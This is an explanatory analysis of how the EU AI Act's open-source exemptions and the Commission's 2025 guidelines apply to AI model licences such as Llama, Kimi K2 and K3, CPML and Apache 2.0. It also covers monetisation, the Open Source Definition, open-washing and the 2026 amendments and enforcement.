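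According to *Recital 104*, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, the other two duties remain because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what data a developer used or how it complied with copyright law.

The open-source exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whatever their licence, and providers of these models have further duties to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta reports that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the model would probably not have been exempt even under an Apache licence.

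AI systems, the finished products that people build around models, have a separate and broader exemption. Under Article 2(12), as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces it, the Act exempts systems that their developers release under such a licence, except for three groups:

- high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff
- systems that the Act prohibits under Article 5
- systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots and generators of synthetic media.

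A program that generates speech belongs to the last group, so its provider must mark the recordings as artificial even if the program is open source.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists Article 25(4), which exempts people who publish open source components from making written agreements with the makers of high-risk systems that use them. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

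### The Commission's test

The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act does not define "open-source", which gives the Commission some flexibility. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, treats Recital 102 as the definition. Under that recital, users must be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model, though the licence may require them to credit the provider and keep the same terms. A recital isn't legally binding, so the Commission had room to decide what "freely" means, and did so in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

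These guidelines aren't binding either, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* notes, but they will guide enforcement. The EU's Court of Justice could still interpret the Act differently.

The Commission requires a licence to grant four rights, and a licence that lacks one of them doesn't qualify:

- **Access:** anyone interested can get the model without paying. The provider may verify users for security, but may not unfairly exclude people, for instance because of their country of origin.
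- **Use:** the provider promises not to use its intellectual property rights to restrict use or charge for it. Conditions may only secure credit for the provider or keep later copies under the same or comparable terms.
- **Modification:** anyone may change the model without payment or other restrictions.
- **Distribution:** people may pass on the model and their own versions of it, subject to limited conditions such as keeping the copyright notice.

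The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research-only use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that depend on the number of users, such as a duty to get a further licence above a certain number of monthly active users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The Commission says a licence must "generally permit use for any purpose" but may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such a restriction must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular users. This exception is hard to reconcile with the rule that a licence's conditions may only require credit and distribution under the same terms. The Commission presumably means the exception as an addition to that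 rule, but it gives no example of an acceptable safety term.

The exception matters for the Responsible AI Licenses, which allow commercial use but forbid a list of purposes. A clause against building biological weapons would surely qualify. Stable Diffusion's ban on medical advice and MiniMax's ban on every military purpose are more doubtful, because each forbids legitimate work as well as abuse. A developer could lose the exemption over one clause that is too broad, even if the rest of the list is reasonable.

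### No charge for the model

Under Recital 103 of the AI Act, components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" don't qualify for the open source exceptions. Article 53(2) doesn't mention money, and *Open Source and AI*, a comparison of EU laws by the French consultancy inno3, calls this an implicit condition.

The recital counts income from technical support and other services related to the component as monetisation. Read literally, that would exclude many companies that publish models under open source licences. IBM sells consulting around Granite, and Z.ai sells access to models it releases under the MIT licence.

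The Commission reads the recital more narrowly. It accepts paid services, even premium versions of the model, as long as they are optional and the model itself remains free to use. It does find monetisation in these cases:

- The provider offers free academic use but charges for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale.
- Users have to buy support or other services to get the model or make it work.
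- The model is available only on the provider's own platform, which charges for access or shows paid advertisements.
- Users have to hand over personal data, unless the provider needs it strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it.

IBM and Z.ai therefore pass the test, though a court could still rule against them by reading the recital literally. A developer who fails the test could argue that a recital cannot add a condition missing from the article. Until a court decides, developers have to plan on the basis of the Commission's reading.

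The guidelines don't address what happens when a developer sells access to a model before publishing its weights. The Commission treats a model as on the market once customers can reach it through an API. A developer that sells such access for two weeks before publishing the weights, as Chinese companies typically do, therefore seems to owe the full set of duties for those two weeks. An American company that waits a hundred days would owe them for all of them, and so would have to write the documentation anyway.

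Recital 103 also makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law are firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in yearly turnover or assets. One such firm can therefore sell a model to another without monetising it in the Act's sense. A non-commercial licence between them would still not qualify as free and open-source, because it restricts use.

### Five licences under the test

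| Licence | Result | Deciding term |
|---|---|---|
| CPML | Fails | Non-commercial use only |
| Llama 3 and 4 | Fails | A separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| Kimi K2 | Probably passes | A duty to show the model's name, on large products only |
| Kimi K3 | Fails | An agreement with Moonshot for larger hosting companies |
| Apache 2.0 | Passes | Only notices and similar conditions |

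The CPML is the easiest licence to judge. The Commission's example of a disqualifying term restricts use to "non-revenue generating, research purposes", and the CPML excludes "revenue-generating activity" in almost the same words. Coqui also monetised the model by selling commercial licences. Article 53 probably never applied to XTTS, because it performs a single task and isn't a general-purpose model. But a developer that released a large language model under the CPML today would have all the duties in that article.

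Llama's licence fails because of its user threshold, which closely matches the Commission's example. Meta's refusal to license Llama 4 to Europeans doesn't obviously take the model outside the Act. When somebody builds a model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission regards the model's developer as the provider, unless the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, including use inside such products. Meta lets Europeans use products that others build on Llama 4, so it would probably have duties in the EU even though nobody there may work with the model directly.

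Kimi K2 is the difficult case because its licence requires only the owners of large products to display the model's name. The Commission accepts attribution terms, but it calls them "restrictions" and elsewhere disqualifies "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds". A strict official could read the two phrases together and reject the licence. The better reading is that the Commission objects to thresholds above which a company needs permission, as its example about additional licensing suggests.

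Kimi K3's licence does not count as free and open-source under the Act. It requires larger hosting companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot, which is a separate commercial licence for a specific use, and the fee Moonshot wants from them counts as monetisation. An insurer may run K3 internally for free, but the licence would have to grant the rights to everyone to qualify. Moonshot therefore needs an EU representative and technical documentation. Training a model with 2.8 trillion weights may well have taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, in which case Moonshot would need both under any licence.

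The licence for Mistral's Devstral 2 doesn't count as free and open-source because it excludes companies by revenue. The Commission doesn't list revenue limits among its examples of disqualifying restrictions, but it allows restrictions only for attribution, distribution under the same terms, and safety.

A provider that releases a model under an Apache licence still has to meet the condition on public information. The Commission asks for at least the model's types of input and output, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a provider can often meet this condition by publishing a model card, the page that describes a model. Google would therefore probably qualify with Gemma 4, but a company that uploaded weights with an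 Apache tag and left the page blank would not.

### Agreement and disagreement with the Open Source Definition

All the terms in the Commission's four examples also breach the Open Source Definition. The Commission and the Open Source Initiative agree that neither non-commercial licences nor Llama's licence counts as open source.

The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Definition about safety restrictions. Criterion 6 of the Definition forbids any restriction on a field of endeavour, however dangerous, so a licence with a narrow ban on weapons could qualify for the Act's exemption and still not be open source. BLOOM, whose licence forbids certain uses, might also qualify if each of its restrictions proved proportionate.

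In other respects the Commission is stricter than the Open Source Definition, because it looks beyond the licence. A seller of open source software may charge for a copy, but a provider who charges for access to a model loses the exemption. A company might also publish a model under Apache 2.0 but make people enter their name and employer before downloading it, so that its sales staff can call them. The licence still meets the Open Source Definition, which doesn't cover such download conditions, but under the guidelines the company has monetised the model.

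The Act also requires much less disclosure than the Open Source AI Definition. A provider does not have to release training code or describe the data in enough detail for somebody to build an equivalent system. The Act's standard is closest to the G7's "open weights" tier, though the Act calls it "open-source".

### Whether the exemption rewards open-washing

inno3, in another article in its series on open source and AI, argues that the Act's minimal definition invites open-washing, and cites Llama. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse raised a similar worry in 2024. If the law asks less of open source developers, a company has a reason to claim the label that goes beyond publicity.

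Before July 2025, Meta could have argued that Llama qualified for the open-source exemption. Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution", and Meta's licence allows all four to nearly everyone. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms is a good answer to the complaint that developers use the open-source label to avoid legal obligations. A developer can still advertise a restricted model as open source, as Mistral did with Devstral 2, but the label brings no legal relief.

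The guidelines do much less about developers who use a permissive licence and disclose little else. Recital 102 attributes "high levels of transparency and openness" to models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. But the weights don't show how a developer trained and tested a model, which the technical documentation would cover. With an Apache licence, even a secretive developer is therefore exempt from explaining its methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can't change this through guidelines because the exemption is in the Act itself.

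Legislators could have set a stricter condition for the exemption. According to *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), Singapore's framework for generative AI expects open-source models to come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain them from scratch. Under that condition, Gemma 4 and nearly every other leading open model would lose the exemption, and small teams that publish useful weights would have to do the paperwork. In defence of the EU's choice, people who download a model can at least test it themselves, the training summary remains compulsory, and the exemption does not cover the most powerful models.

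The exemption also offers only a modest benefit. A provider who claims it must still publish some of the information it would otherwise give to companies building on its model, so it mainly avoids preparing documentation for regulators and the cost of an EU representative. That matters to a small team in Seoul or Toronto, but it would hardly influence Moonshot, which stands to earn far more in fees from other companies that host its models. The exemption might encourage some developers to drop restrictions that earn them nothing.

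There is little evidence of abuse so far. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found little reporting on compliance on Hugging Face and suggests that some publishers may be relying on the exemption without meeting its conditions. It cites earlier work in which fewer than half of the models had a model card. However, this is a guess about publishers' motives, and most of them probably don't need the exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who fine-tune somebody else's model become providers only in exceptional cases. The Commission's rule of thumb is that fine-tuning must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, far more than a hobbyist would use.

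### The 2026 amendments and the start of enforcement

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 unchanged. The amended Article 25(4) still has an exception for open source components, which does not cover general-purpose models.

Two other amendments affect open source systems indirectly. The duties for high-risk systems, which apply under any licence, now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Omnibus also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual material depicting real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers audio as well as images. It applies to open source systems because Article 2(12) doesn't exempt prohibited ones. A developer of a general tool breaks the ban only if such material is a foreseeable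 and reproducible result and the tool lacks reasonable safeguards. When regulators judge whether a developer has done enough to correct misuse, they should consider how it released the system, including whether it did so as open source.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

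The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative by now. A qualifying licence removes those duties, so a company that has done neither would have to show that it qualifies for the exemption. The Commission doesn't appear to have published any decision on a claimed open source exemption, and it isn't publicly known whether any recipient of the August requests claimed one.

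A dispute is more likely over a recent model than over the best-known examples. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models put on the market before 2 August 2025, which include Llama 3, Llama 4 and Kimi K2. Devstral 2, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open came later and have no grace period.

Customers could also complain. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement"; 高, 2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider for inadequate documentation. If a German software firm building on Devstral 2 asked Mistral how the model behaves in certain conditions, and Mistral replied that open source models are exempt, the firm could send the AI Office the licence and point to the revenue limit.
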